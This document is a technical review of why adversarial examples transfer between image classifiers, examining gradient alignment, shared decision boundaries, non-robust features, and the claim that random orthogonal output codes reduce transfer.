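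A cosine of 0.02 is also larger than chance would typically produce. These networks take in about 150,000 numbers per picture, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.003. With a cosine of 0.02, a transfer attack has to change the picture 50 times as much as a white-box attack to raise the loss by the same amount. Liu and colleagues' transferable changes were nearly 20 times as large as the small ones that fooled only the substitute, so the formula is not wildly off.

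But a straight-line approximation is hard to trust at such distances. Liu and colleagues found that the gradient's direction changes dramatically as the picture moves away from the original. Cosines measured at the original picture are therefore a poor guide to the loss where the attack ends up. To predict transfer there, one has to look at where the target's answer changes.

### Decision boundaries that lie close together

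A decision boundary separates the inputs that a model assigns to one class from those it assigns to another. Liu and colleagues drew the boundaries of all five networks around a photograph of an anemone fish, on a flat slice through the space of pictures. One axis followed the gradient of the network VGG-16, and the other followed a random perpendicular direction. The five boundaries nearly coincided, and all of them were closer to the photograph along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. VGG-16 also gave a wrong answer in a small region near the photograph where the other networks did not. An attack that stops in such a region will not transfer, which may be why small changes transferred so badly. This evidence comes from only one photograph and one slice.

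Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries over the whole MNIST test set. They moved each image in a fixed direction until the first model changed its answer, did the same with the second model, and took the difference between the two distances. For two neural networks and the direction of an attack, the first boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the gap between the boundaries was 0.32. The attacks moved each image a distance of 5, well past both boundaries. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop the attack. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of the nearest image from another class.

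Tramèr and colleagues also asked how many separate directions lead across the boundary. The straight-line approximation makes it possible to count them. Suppose a change of the allowed length fools the model when its cosine with the gradient is at least α. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular changes add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of these changes can fool the model. With α = 0.2, the limit is 25. Two perpendicular attacks can therefore both fool the same model, which makes low cosines between gradients less surprising.

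On a pair of fully connected MNIST networks, an average of 44 independent directions of change per image fooled the first network, and 25 of these also fooled the second. Random changes drawn from the space these directions span fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With convolutional networks, 15 directions fooled the first network, and only about two of these also fooled the second.

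If two models have decision boundaries that are close together, an example made to fool one will almost certainly fool the other once the change to the input is large enough. This does not explain why separately trained models would have boundaries in the same places.

### Predictive features that people do not notice

One explanation is that the models learn the same patterns from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. For example, if y · f(x) averages 0.5 for a faint texture and an attacker can lower it by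 0.8 on every image, the average drops to −0.3 and the texture now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

To show that real datasets contain useful features that are not robust, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to a person:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and pick a different class by a fixed rule, for example cat.
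2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Add the altered image to the new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

On CIFAR-10, the new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It can't have learned this from the visible dogs and cats in its training data, because they were labeled as the wrong class. The small alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. When Ilyas and colleagues picked the new class at random in step 1, accuracy rose to 63.3%. That result is slightly weaker evidence, because the visible features no longer favor a wrong answer and can carry a little information about the right one.

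If two networks learn the same fragile features, an attack that flips those features in one should flip them in the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on a set of relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images. Five architectures is a small sample, but results from the other studies also support this explanation. When Liu and colleagues' attacks on VGG-16 fooled two networks, both gave the same wrong label in 13% to 43% of cases, depending on the networks and the attack. With 1,000 possible labels, agreement by chance would be rare.

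Tramèr and colleagues also produced transferable examples without a substitute model. To make a model classify a three as a seven, they computed the average three and the average seven, then moved the image in the direction from the first to the second. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 98% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from nearly 100% to 76%. The change left a faint second digit in some pictures, but the true digit remained obvious. Since the direction was computed from the data alone, the models must have shared a weakness that came from the data.

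They also found a case where transfer fails. They took the same threes and sevens and altered two central pixels so that the product of their values was negative for a three and positive for a seven. A linear classifier can't use this clue, but a quadratic one can multiply pixels together and relies on it. Before the alteration, attacks transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but an attack on one did not work on the other. Models trained on the same data can therefore have separate weaknesses if they learn different features.

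The shared-feature account does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed alterations that do not transfer and found that a network can't learn a good classifier from them. Some weaknesses therefore seem to belong to one network only. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that such weaknesses arise because networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can change many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a large error in the feature that matters. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 neurons, more overlap went with more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. For the overlaps to cause transfer, separately trained networks would have to overlap the same features in similar ways. Gorton and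 Lewis's main experiments concern the vulnerability of individual networks and do not test this.

### Adversarially trained substitutes

*Defense That Attacks*, a study from December 2025, found that networks that had learned to ignore fragile features through adversarial training made good substitutes, which suggests that these features don't cause all transfer. The study compared four small ImageNet networks as substitutes, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, against eight larger targets, also in both versions. It used a momentum attack with a limit of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

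| Substitute | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained substitutes produced more effective attacks than ordinary ones against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets, and the difference was very large when the target was adversarially trained. It appeared both within and between convolutional networks and vision transformers. An evaluation that attacks a defended model only from ordinary substitutes will therefore make the defence look much stronger than it is.

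The rows of the table are safer to compare than the columns. Most of the adversarially trained networks classified only 57% to 69% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. They were also trained against changes of at most 2/255, while the test allowed 16/255. A feature that survives the smaller change may well fail under the larger one, so the result is compatible with the shared-feature account if "fragile" is relative to the size of the attack. The study's explanation is that adversarially trained networks rely more on the object's shape, which other networks also use, and less on local texture. It illustrates this with a few pictures. The findings of Demontis and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that adversarial training makes the substitute's loss smoother. The study does not separate the two explanations.

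### Attacks on the input and attacks inside the network

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that an adversarial example can transfer between two networks even if they represent the image differently internally. Suppose one network computes features φ(x) and outputs the weighted sum w · φ(x), while a second has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks return the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore affects both outputs in the same way.

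A change δ made directly to the features, by contrast, shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first network, the second shift is equally likely to help or hurt the attacker. With 512 features, its average size is about 3.5% of the first shift's.

Experiments by Gupta and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained ten copies of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and looked for a single change that would push 20 images of one class into another chosen class. When they applied the change to the pixels, it worked about as well, or slightly less well, on copies not used in the attack. When they applied it to the numbers inside a layer, it still fooled the attacked copies but rarely the others. The first layer was a partial exception, probably because the copies had not yet diverged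 much there. The pixel changes were very large, with limits from 0.25 to 1.0, so the test doesn't show whether subtle attacks would transfer. The proof also assumes the two networks compute the same function, whereas real networks agree only on most ordinary images.

A measure of internal similarity may therefore be a poor guide to transfer. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) used centered kernel alignment, which checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. Scores for pairs of convolutional networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. A decision tree could predict transfer rates with over 90% accuracy for some attacks, but the results varied between subsets of the data, and Klause and Bunzel do not claim that the relationship holds in general. Katzir and Elovici (2021), cited in *Reasoning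 Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), found it nearly impossible to tell in advance whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen target.

### If only the output code changes

If the shared-feature account is right, transfer should hardly change when a developer replaces only the one-hot codewords and keeps the same data, architecture and training procedure. A codeword is another name for a class, so any pattern that predicts the class also predicts the codeword, and the target should often give the same wrong class as the substitute. Transfer may change more if the network learns each entry of the code separately. For instance, the second entry of the four-class Hadamard code separates A and C from B and D, and the best features for that split may differ from those that single out A.

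The boundary account also predicts little change, because new codewords do not move the gaps between the classes in the data. If the code shifts the boundaries slightly, the effect should appear under a tight pixel limit and disappear under a loose one.

The gradient account makes no fixed prediction about output encodings. Suppose a network returns z and is trained with squared error towards a one-hot codeword t. If the output and codeword are both rotated, to Qz and Qt, the loss is unchanged because ‖Qz − Qt‖² = ‖z − t‖², so the input gradients of the two networks are identical. A random orthogonal code can therefore reduce transfer only if it comes with a different loss or leads training to different weights in the earlier layers. The test is whether the cosine between the input gradients of a coded and a one-hot network is lower than the cosine between those of two one-hot networks with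 different random starts.

The direction of the attack also matters, because the cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the substitute. If attacks transfer easily from a one-hot network to a coded one but not back, misaligned gradients can't be the whole reason, and the coded network may simply have a loss that is hard to attack. Kim and colleagues argue that training towards one-hot labels itself makes the gradients of separate networks similar.

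## The argument that one-hot labels make models share weaknesses

Kim and colleagues first circulated their argument in 2019 and published it at a computer vision conference in March 2020. It has four premises:

1. With one-hot labels and cross-entropy, the true class alone fixes the signs of the logit gradient (the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits), so all models agree on them.
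2. This agreement carries back through the layers, which makes the input gradients of separate models similar.
3. Similar input gradients cause adversarial examples to transfer.
4. A longer code made of real numbers breaks the agreement and therefore reduces transfer.

There is good evidence that similar gradients cause transfer, at least in small networks. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks resisted transferred attacks better when their gradients were less aligned. The argument's other premises need more scrutiny.

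### Agreement at the logits

The logit derivative pᵢ − tᵢ follows in two steps. For an image of class y, writing out the softmax in the cross-entropy gives

L = −z_y + ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum, which is pᵢ. The term −z_y contributes −1 for the true class and nothing for the others. Together they give pᵢ − tᵢ, the probability minus the label. Softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the entry for the true class is always negative and all the others are positive. As Kim and colleagues say, these signs are the same for any architecture and any network output, so the first premise is correct.

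In fact, the networks agree on more than signs. Let a be the total probability that a network gives to the wrong classes, and let qᵢ be the share of a that goes to wrong class i. The logit gradient is then a times a vector with −1 in the place of the true class and the shares everywhere else. If a second network divides its own doubt into shares rᵢ, the cosine between the two logit gradients is

cos θ = (1 + q · r) / (√(1 + ‖q‖²) · √(1 + ‖r‖²)).

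The shares are never negative, so the numerator is at least 1. The shares also add up to 1, so ‖q‖² and ‖r‖² are at most 1 and the denominator is at most 2. The cosine is therefore at least 1/2.

Suppose two networks classify an image of class A. One gives the three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their logit gradients are (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4), with a cosine of 0.87. The cosine approaches 1/2 only if nearly all of each network's probability for the wrong classes is on one class, and that class differs between the networks. With two classes, the cosine is always 1.

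This bound doesn't depend on what the networks have learned, so it also holds for a network with random weights. Nobody would expect an attack on such a network to transfer, and agreement at the logits therefore can't be enough to produce shared weaknesses.

The fixed signs depend on the loss as well as the labels. A network trained with squared error on one-hot labels might return (1.1, −0.1, 0.2) for an image of class A. The gradient of the squared error is then proportional to (0.1, −0.1, 0.2), which reverses the fixed signs for the first two classes. But an attacker can use a different loss from the one used in training. If they apply softmax and cross-entropy to these three numbers, the gradient has the fixed signs again.

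### From the logits to the pixels

An attacker changes pixels, so what matters is the input gradient. To get from one gradient to the other, backpropagation uses the network's Jacobian. This is a table J with a row for each logit and a column for each pixel, and each entry is the rate at which that logit changes as that pixel gets brighter. By the chain rule,

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − t).

One-hot labels constrain p − t but not J. The table below shows three networks, each with two input pixels and three logits. The first has the logit gradient (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) from the example above, and the other two have (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Adding suitable constants to each network's logits would produce the probabilities that these gradients imply.

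| | Substitute | Target 1 | Target 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the two pixels on logit A | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Effect on logit B | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Effect on logit C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Input gradient | (−0.3, 0.3) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Cosine with the substitute's logit gradient | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cosine with the substitute's input gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 |

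An attacker with this substitute darkens the first pixel by ε and brightens the second by ε. The two changes cancel in target 1, so its logits stay the same. In target 2, the logit of the true class rises by 2ε, which makes the target more confident in the right answer. Both targets' logits match the substitute's as closely as before.

Two networks with the same Jacobian can still have input gradients that differ in sign. Suppose a pixel raises logit B, lowers logit C at the same rate and has no effect on logit A. With the two logit gradients above, its entry in the input gradient is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 for one network and 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 for the other. The signs differ because, of the two wrong classes, the first network gives more probability to B and the second gives more to C.

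Large networks behave similarly. Liu and colleagues attacked their five ImageNet networks with the loss ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. Its logit gradient is p/(1 − p) times that of cross-entropy, so the cosine between two networks' logit gradients is still at least 1/2. The average cosine at the pixels was at most 0.04, so almost all of the agreement was lost in backpropagation from the logits to the pixels.

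Adam and colleagues provide a cleaner counterexample. Their models were all small digit classifiers with labels for the same ten classes, yet half of the pairs learned perpendicular gradients while the other half learned parallel ones.

Kim and colleagues present this premise tentatively, writing that their experiments "suggest" that the correlation can reach the input. They measured a moderate correlation there on small MNIST networks. This requires training to have given the networks similar Jacobians, which shared predictive features would do whatever labels were used.

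### Counting sign patterns

Kim and colleagues explain the benefit of a longer code by counting the possible patterns of signs at the output. With one-hot labels and cross-entropy, each class allows only one pattern, so there are as many patterns as classes. With squared error and a code of length l, each of the l signs can be positive or negative, giving 2ˡ patterns, a 603-digit number when l = 2,000. Only a small fraction of these patterns would push an image into the wrong class. Kim and colleagues conclude that an attacker is less likely to pick a harmful one.

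This argument would be good against an attacker who picked a pattern at random, but a gradient attack computes one. Tramèr and colleagues note that adversarial examples occupy a negligible fraction of the input space. Harmful directions are therefore already extremely rare for an ordinary one-hot network, yet gradient attacks find them.

Most of the new patterns are also irrelevant to the classifier's decision. If all codewords have the same length, the nearest codeword is the one with the largest inner product cᵢ · z, where z is the network's output. With ten classes, the decision depends only on the nine independent differences between these scores. In a 2,000-dimensional output space, a random direction has on average 9/2,000 of its squared length in the nine dimensions that affect the decision.

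A better version of the argument, which doesn't rely on counting, is that the output gradients of two coded networks may be largely unrelated, so an attack computed on one would change the input in a poor direction for fooling the other. Whether this is true depends on the loss the attacker uses.

### Squared error and the margin loss

For an output z and the right codeword c, the gradient of the squared error ‖z − c‖² is 2(z − c), divided by l if the error is averaged over the entries. After successful training z is close to c, so the gradient reflects only the small error that remains. The fast gradient sign method ignores the gradient's size, so a small gradient still works unless the numbers round to zero. The gradient's direction is a problem for the attack because the remaining errors can differ between networks and need not point towards another class.

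Suppose class A has the codeword (0.6, 0.8) and class B has (−0.8, 0.6). Two networks classify an image of class A correctly.

| | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | (0.63, 0.76) | (0.56, 0.77) |
| Gradient of the squared error | (0.06, −0.08) | (−0.08, −0.06) |
| Gradient of the margin loss | (−2.8, −0.4) | (−2.8, −0.4) |

The squared-error gradients are perpendicular, as Kim and colleagues would want. But for the first network, following this gradient works badly even in a white-box attack. Moving the output along it raises the squared error but pushes the output further onto the correct side of the boundary with class B.

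The margin loss in the last row compares the distance to the right codeword with the distance to the nearest wrong one, which has the codeword c_w:

M = ‖z − c‖² − ‖z − c_w‖².

The classifier is wrong when M is positive. When we multiply out the squares, ‖z‖² cancels and M becomes 2z · (c_w − c) plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to z is therefore 2(c_w − c), where c_w is the wrong codeword and c is the right one. The leftover error does not appear in this gradient, and the output z affects it only by determining which wrong codeword is nearest.

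Suppose two networks share an orthogonal codebook with codewords of length β. If the same wrong codeword is nearest in both, their margin gradients at the output are identical. If the nearest wrong codewords differ, the inner product of c_w − c and c_w′ − c is β², because the cross terms are zero. Each vector has length √2 β, so the cosine is β²/(2β²) = 1/2. Orthogonal codes therefore give the same lower bound as one-hot labels, and an attacker who uses this loss still gets any agreement at the output that one-hot labels would force.

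If the two networks use different codebooks, a cosine at the output is meaningless, and the attacker has to compare input gradients. But the attacker can still treat the scores cᵢ · z as logits. Applying softmax and cross-entropy to these scores again gives a gradient of probability minus label, with one negative entry and the rest positive. The attacker can get these fixed signs from any code whose codewords have equal length, provided the scores are first rescaled so that the softmax doesn't saturate.

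Kim and colleagues use a version of the margin loss for their white-box attacks, capped once the output is closer to the wrong codeword than to the right one by a set amount. The earlier *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (Saito and Roy, 2018) used plain distances instead of squared ones, which brings the leftover error back. The gradient of a plain distance always has length 1, so near the right codeword the direction of a tiny error counts as much as the direction towards the wrong class. This handicap shrinks as the attack moves the output away from the right codeword.

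Saito and Roy's white-box results on CIFAR-10 show how much the attack's loss can distort a measurement. They compared three versions of a standard convolutional network (DenseNet): one-hot labels with cross-entropy, one-hot labels with squared error, and random codewords of length 128 with squared error. Both one-hot versions had a softmax layer. The table gives accuracy under attack with ε = 0.1. For the networks trained with squared error, the attacks also used squared error.

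| Labels and training loss | One step | Ten steps | 40 smaller steps, random start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-hot, cross-entropy | 19.3% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| One-hot, squared error | 66.6% | 24.0% | 60.8% |
| Random codewords, squared error | 60.4% | 39.0% | 83.9% |

The two multi-step attacks perform almost identically against the ordinary network, and both beat the single-step attack. But the 40-step attack does much worse than the single-step attack against the network with random codewords. This is a sign of gradient masking, because a working attack gets stronger with more steps. The table also shows that changing only the loss, while keeping one-hot labels, produces much of the apparent gain.

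A later attack on a similar defence removed all of its apparent robustness. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave each class a preset centre, trained the network to place its features near the right one, and reported better robustness even under strong adaptive attacks. The classifier picks the class with the nearest centre, so the centres act as codewords. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that the original attacks were weak because they applied cross-entropy to the negative distances. The largest of these tended to be near 0 and the rest near −200. Since e⁻²⁰⁰ is about 10⁻⁸⁷, the softmax gives the right class a probability of 1 to within rounding, and the gradient almost vanishes.

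Dividing the distances by a large constant lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. Minimising the squared distance to each wrong centre in turn then lowered it to below 0.5% with ε = 0.031. When the network fits the image well, this objective pulls the output in almost the same direction as the margin loss. These white-box attacks don't measure transfer, but they show that a network with preset class vectors can look robust only because the attacker used the wrong loss. The same mistake would weaken any transfer attack made on such a substitute.

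A weak loss on the substitute can't explain all of a coded target's resistance to transfer attacks. On MNIST, Kim and colleagues found that coded targets resisted examples made on an ordinary one-hot substitute, for which cross-entropy is a suitable loss. Coded targets must therefore differ from one-hot targets in some other way. Two thought experiments help narrow down where the resistance could come from.

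### Rotating a finished model

Take a trained one-hot network and add one fixed step at the end. Multiply each logit by a codeword of length 1 from a random orthogonal code and add up the results:

z′ = z₁c₁ + … + zₖcₖ.

The new network outputs a vector z′ with the same dimension as the codewords and picks the class whose codeword is nearest. Because the codewords are perpendicular and have length 1, the inner product cᵢ · z′ equals zᵢ, the old network's logit for class i. The nearest codeword therefore belongs to the class with the largest logit, so the new network makes the same decision as the old one on every input.

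With the length-6 codebook from the first section and the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, the new output is (−0.45, −0.64, 1.68, 0.19, −0.85, 1.37). Its inner products with the four codewords are 2.03, 1.01, −0.02 and −1.01, which are the original logits apart from rounding.

Any adversarial example that fooled the original network also fools this one. The output is longer, uses real-valued codewords, and looks like a random orthogonal code, but the transfer rate from every substitute is unchanged.

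At the new output, the true class no longer fixes the signs of the cross-entropy gradient. If class A is the true one, the third entry of the gradient is 0.01 when the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, but −0.16 when they are 0.50, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.05. Changing the axes of the output space can change these signs, but it doesn't change the network's decisions, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before.

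Kim and colleagues also argue that an attacker can cause an error in a one-hot network by lowering the output of a single neuron, whereas in a coded network no single neuron is responsible. No single neuron is responsible in the rotated network either, but the attacker can still lower the score c · z′ for the right codeword, which equals the output of the original neuron.

This argument does not depend on how the original network was trained, but it leaves unresolved what happens if the developer uses the new output encoding during training.

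### Rotating the codebook before training

The second thought experiment changes the codebook before training begins. Suppose the last layer is linear, so z = Wh + b, where h contains the features from the previous layer. The loss is the squared error between z and the correct codeword c. Let Q be any rotation or reflection of the l-dimensional output space, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix.

In the first run, the codewords are c₁ to cₖ, and the last layer starts with weights W and constants b. In the second run, the codewords are Qc₁ to Qcₖ, and the last layer starts with QW and Qb. Both runs use the same starting weights for the earlier layers and the same images in the same order.

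1. The second network's first output is QWh + Qb = Qz. If the first network's error is r = z − c, the second network's error is Qr.
2. The gradient for W is proportional to rhᵀ in the first run and to Qrhᵀ in the second. After the step, the second run's last layer is still Q times the first run's. The same holds for b.
3. The error signal that reaches the earlier layers is proportional to Wᵀr in the first run. In the second it is proportional to (QW)ᵀQr = WᵀQᵀQr = Wᵀr. The earlier layers therefore change in exactly the same way.

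The same three steps apply to every later update. This also holds with momentum, because the running total of the rotated gradients equals the original running total rotated by Q. After training, the second network's outputs are the first network's outputs rotated by Q, and its codewords are rotated by Q too. The distance from the output to each codeword is therefore the same in both networks, so they give the same answer to every input.

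In practice, developers draw the starting weights at random rather than rotating them to match the codebook. If every rotation of W and b is as likely as the original, a fresh draw has the same distribution as a rotated one. Independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a common variance meet this condition. Under these assumptions, the distribution of trained classifiers is the same for both codebooks.

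Several papers prove the corresponding result for rotated inputs. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) uses the same kind of induction for the first layer. *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2020) derives it from a general lemma that if a transformation leaves a function unchanged, the function's gradient transforms in a matching way. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) goes from single runs to distributions, using linear regression as its example.

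This result depends on the optimiser. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) proves the version for rotated inputs for gradient descent with and without momentum, and contrasts it with Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients. This rescaling depends on the axes, so a rotation can change how a model trains. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) notes that sign flips and permutations still leave training with Adam equivalent. With Adam, one orthogonal code could therefore in principle train better or worse than another.

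Kim and colleagues' MNIST experiments fit the assumptions fairly well. They used a momentum optimiser and compared the last layer's output directly with the codeword. Their dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, acts before the fully connected layers, so it doesn't interfere with a rotation of the final output. The main uncertainty is the starting weights, which many software libraries draw from a uniform distribution. That distribution is not symmetric under rotation, but with many weights this probably makes little difference.

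Any set of k perpendicular codewords of norm β can be rotated into any other such set in the same output space. One such set is a one-hot code with β in place of the 1. With ten classes and 2,000 outputs, each codeword has β in the position of its class and 0 in the other 1,999 positions, so the target for 1,990 of the outputs is always 0. Under the assumptions above, training with this code produces the same distribution of classifiers as training with a random orthogonal code.

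This implies that the average transfer rate should not change if a developer replaces the random orthogonal code with the padded one-hot code and keeps the loss, length and scale fixed. The rate should also be the same whether two independently trained networks use the same orthogonal codebook or different ones, as long as the attack uses a loss that rotates with the code, such as the margin loss.

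### Loss, scale and length

Under the rotation argument, Kim and colleagues' code could still produce a different classifier in three ways. The most obvious is the switch from cross-entropy to squared error, which changes which images produce large updates. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the true class's lead grows, while squared error is lowest when the output matches the codeword and rises again if the output overshoots it.

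Scale also matters, although dividing outputs and codewords by β leaves every decoding decision the same. Write the outputs as z = βu. Under gradient descent, a code with scale β then behaves like a code with scale 1 whose last layer starts β times smaller and whose earlier layers have a learning rate β² times larger. With Kim and colleagues' β of 1,000, the learning rate for the earlier layers is a million times larger. Averaging the squared error over 2,000 entries instead of ten divides all gradients by 200, which still leaves a factor of 5,000. This probably influences the features the network learns.

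Scale also complicates comparisons of gradient size. Adam and colleagues found that networks with larger Jacobians were easier to fool and warned that this can confound comparisons between models. Multiplying a network's outputs and codewords by 1,000 makes its Jacobian 1,000 times larger without changing any decisions, so one would have to divide each Jacobian by the scale of its code before comparing them.

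In the padded one-hot code, the extra outputs have a target of zero for every image, so they carry no information about the class. Their random starting weights still contribute to the error signal, which pushes the network to shrink its features until those weights have become small. Longer codes have more of these outputs, so length could affect training, though it isn't clear why this should reduce transfer. The evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that longer codes were much more robust on MNIST, but they describe β as dependent on the length, so their comparison may have varied both. Saito and Roy found no significant difference between a length of 128 and lengths of 64, 256 and 1,024.

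Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification*, offer a different explanation of why unusual labels might help. They suggest that labels made of more varied numbers give a stronger training signal. They trained CIFAR networks to output a grid of numbers for each class, such as a spectrogram of a voice saying the class name, and classified by the nearest grid. Random grids made the networks about as robust as spectrograms did, and both beat one-hot labels under white-box attacks. Grids filled with a single constant did worse than the other grids, which Chen and colleagues attribute to lower entropy, a measure of how varied the numbers in a label are.

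The rotation argument rules this explanation out for a linear last layer trained with squared error. A rotation can turn a padded one-hot code, which has very low entropy, into a dense random one without changing the distribution of trained classifiers. The argument doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues' networks, so entropy could matter in them. They have several nonlinear layers after the features and a loss that treats large errors in each entry differently from small ones.

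The constant grids seem to fail for a simpler, geometric reason. They all lie on a single line in the output space, so no rotation can turn them into an orthogonal code, and the network has to tell the classes apart by one number. With 100 classes spread over a range of 80, neighbouring classes are only about 0.8 apart in each entry. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 19% and 34%, compared with about 70% for one-hot labels.

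Chen and colleagues also tested short random labels, which made networks about as robust as the long ones did. They argue that the loss doesn't explain the benefits of long, varied labels, because the short labels used the same loss and did worse when training data was scarce. That reasoning works for learning from little data, but the short labels roughly matched the long ones on robustness, so the loss remains a plausible cause there. The attacks also used each network's own training loss, which may have made the networks with unusual labels look more robust than they were.

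## Experiments with random orthogonal codes

In 2019, Kim and colleagues compared one-hot networks with coded ones. If the rotation argument holds, any difference between the two must come from the loss, the length of the code or its scale.

### Four digit classifiers

The MNIST experiments test the claim most directly because none of these networks had adversarial training. Kim and colleagues trained two small convolutional architectures, A and C, each with one-hot labels and with codewords of length 2,000. All four networks were about 99% accurate on unaltered digits. The attack used a single gradient-sign step with ε = 0.2. The table shows the target's percentage accuracy under attack, with white-box results in brackets.

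| Target | Images made on one-hot A | Coded A | One-hot C | Coded C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-hot A | (34.9) | 93.6 | 56.8 | 95.5 |
| Coded A | 88.7 | (54.9) | 92.5 | 82.9 |
| One-hot C | 30.1 | 83.6 | (22.5) | 93.3 |
| Coded C | 94.3 | 87.5 | 96.1 | (70.5) |

Comparisons are cleanest within a column, because every target there receives the same images. On images made on one-hot C, one-hot A was 56.8% accurate and coded A was 92.5% accurate. The same images reduced one-hot C to 22.5%, so the attack was not weak. The gap was even larger for images made on one-hot A, on which one-hot C was 30.1% accurate and coded C was 94.3% accurate. The coded targets clearly resist these images better, although other images might still fool them.

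Kim and colleagues summarise each target by its average over the three substitutes. This understates the difference, because two of the three substitutes for a one-hot target are coded networks, which produce weak attacks. An attacker would choose the best substitute available, so the lowest figure is more informative.

| Target | Average over substitutes | Strongest substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
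| One-hot A | 82.0 | 56.8 (one-hot C) |
| Coded A | 88.0 | 82.9 (coded C) |
| One-hot C | 69.0 | 30.1 (one-hot A) |
| Coded C | 92.6 | 87.5 (coded A) |

The coded version's advantage grows from 6 to 26 points for A and from 24 to 57 points for C. In both cases, the strongest substitute uses the same kind of code as the target.

### Coded networks as substitutes

Attacks generated on a coded substitute often fail even against the substitute itself. Under the white-box attack, model C kept 70.5% accuracy with coded outputs but only 22.5% with one-hot outputs. This alone keeps transfer rates from coded substitutes low.

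A rough correction is to divide the target's error rate by the substitute's. Images made on one-hot C caused error rates of 77.5% on one-hot C and 43.2% on one-hot A, a ratio of 0.56. For coded C and coded A, the error rates were 29.5% and 17.1%, a ratio of 0.58. By this measure, attacks transfer from C to A about as well with the codes as with one-hot outputs. From A to C, they transfer less well with the codes, with a ratio of 0.28 compared with 1.07 for one-hot outputs. These ratios are approximate because the totals don't show whether the same images fooled both networks.

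It is unclear whether the one-step attacks on coded networks used squared error or the margin loss. Squared error would partly explain why the attacks were weak, because its gradient mostly reflects leftover error.

### Correlations between gradients

To test whether the code makes gradients less alike, Kim and colleagues trained pairs of A networks from different starting weights and correlated the signs of their gradients at the pixels and at the two convolutional layers. For the convolutional layers, they first averaged over channels because the order of the filters is arbitrary.

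| Gradient taken at | Two one-hot networks | Two coded networks | One of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input pixels | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| First convolutional layer | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Second convolutional layer | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

If positive and negative signs are equally common, a correlation of r means the signs agree at a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the pixels. That is about 68% for the one-hot pair, 54% for the coded pair and 51% for the mixed pair, compared with 50% by chance. Across architectures, the input correlation between A and C was 0.25 when both were one-hot and 0.09 when both were coded.

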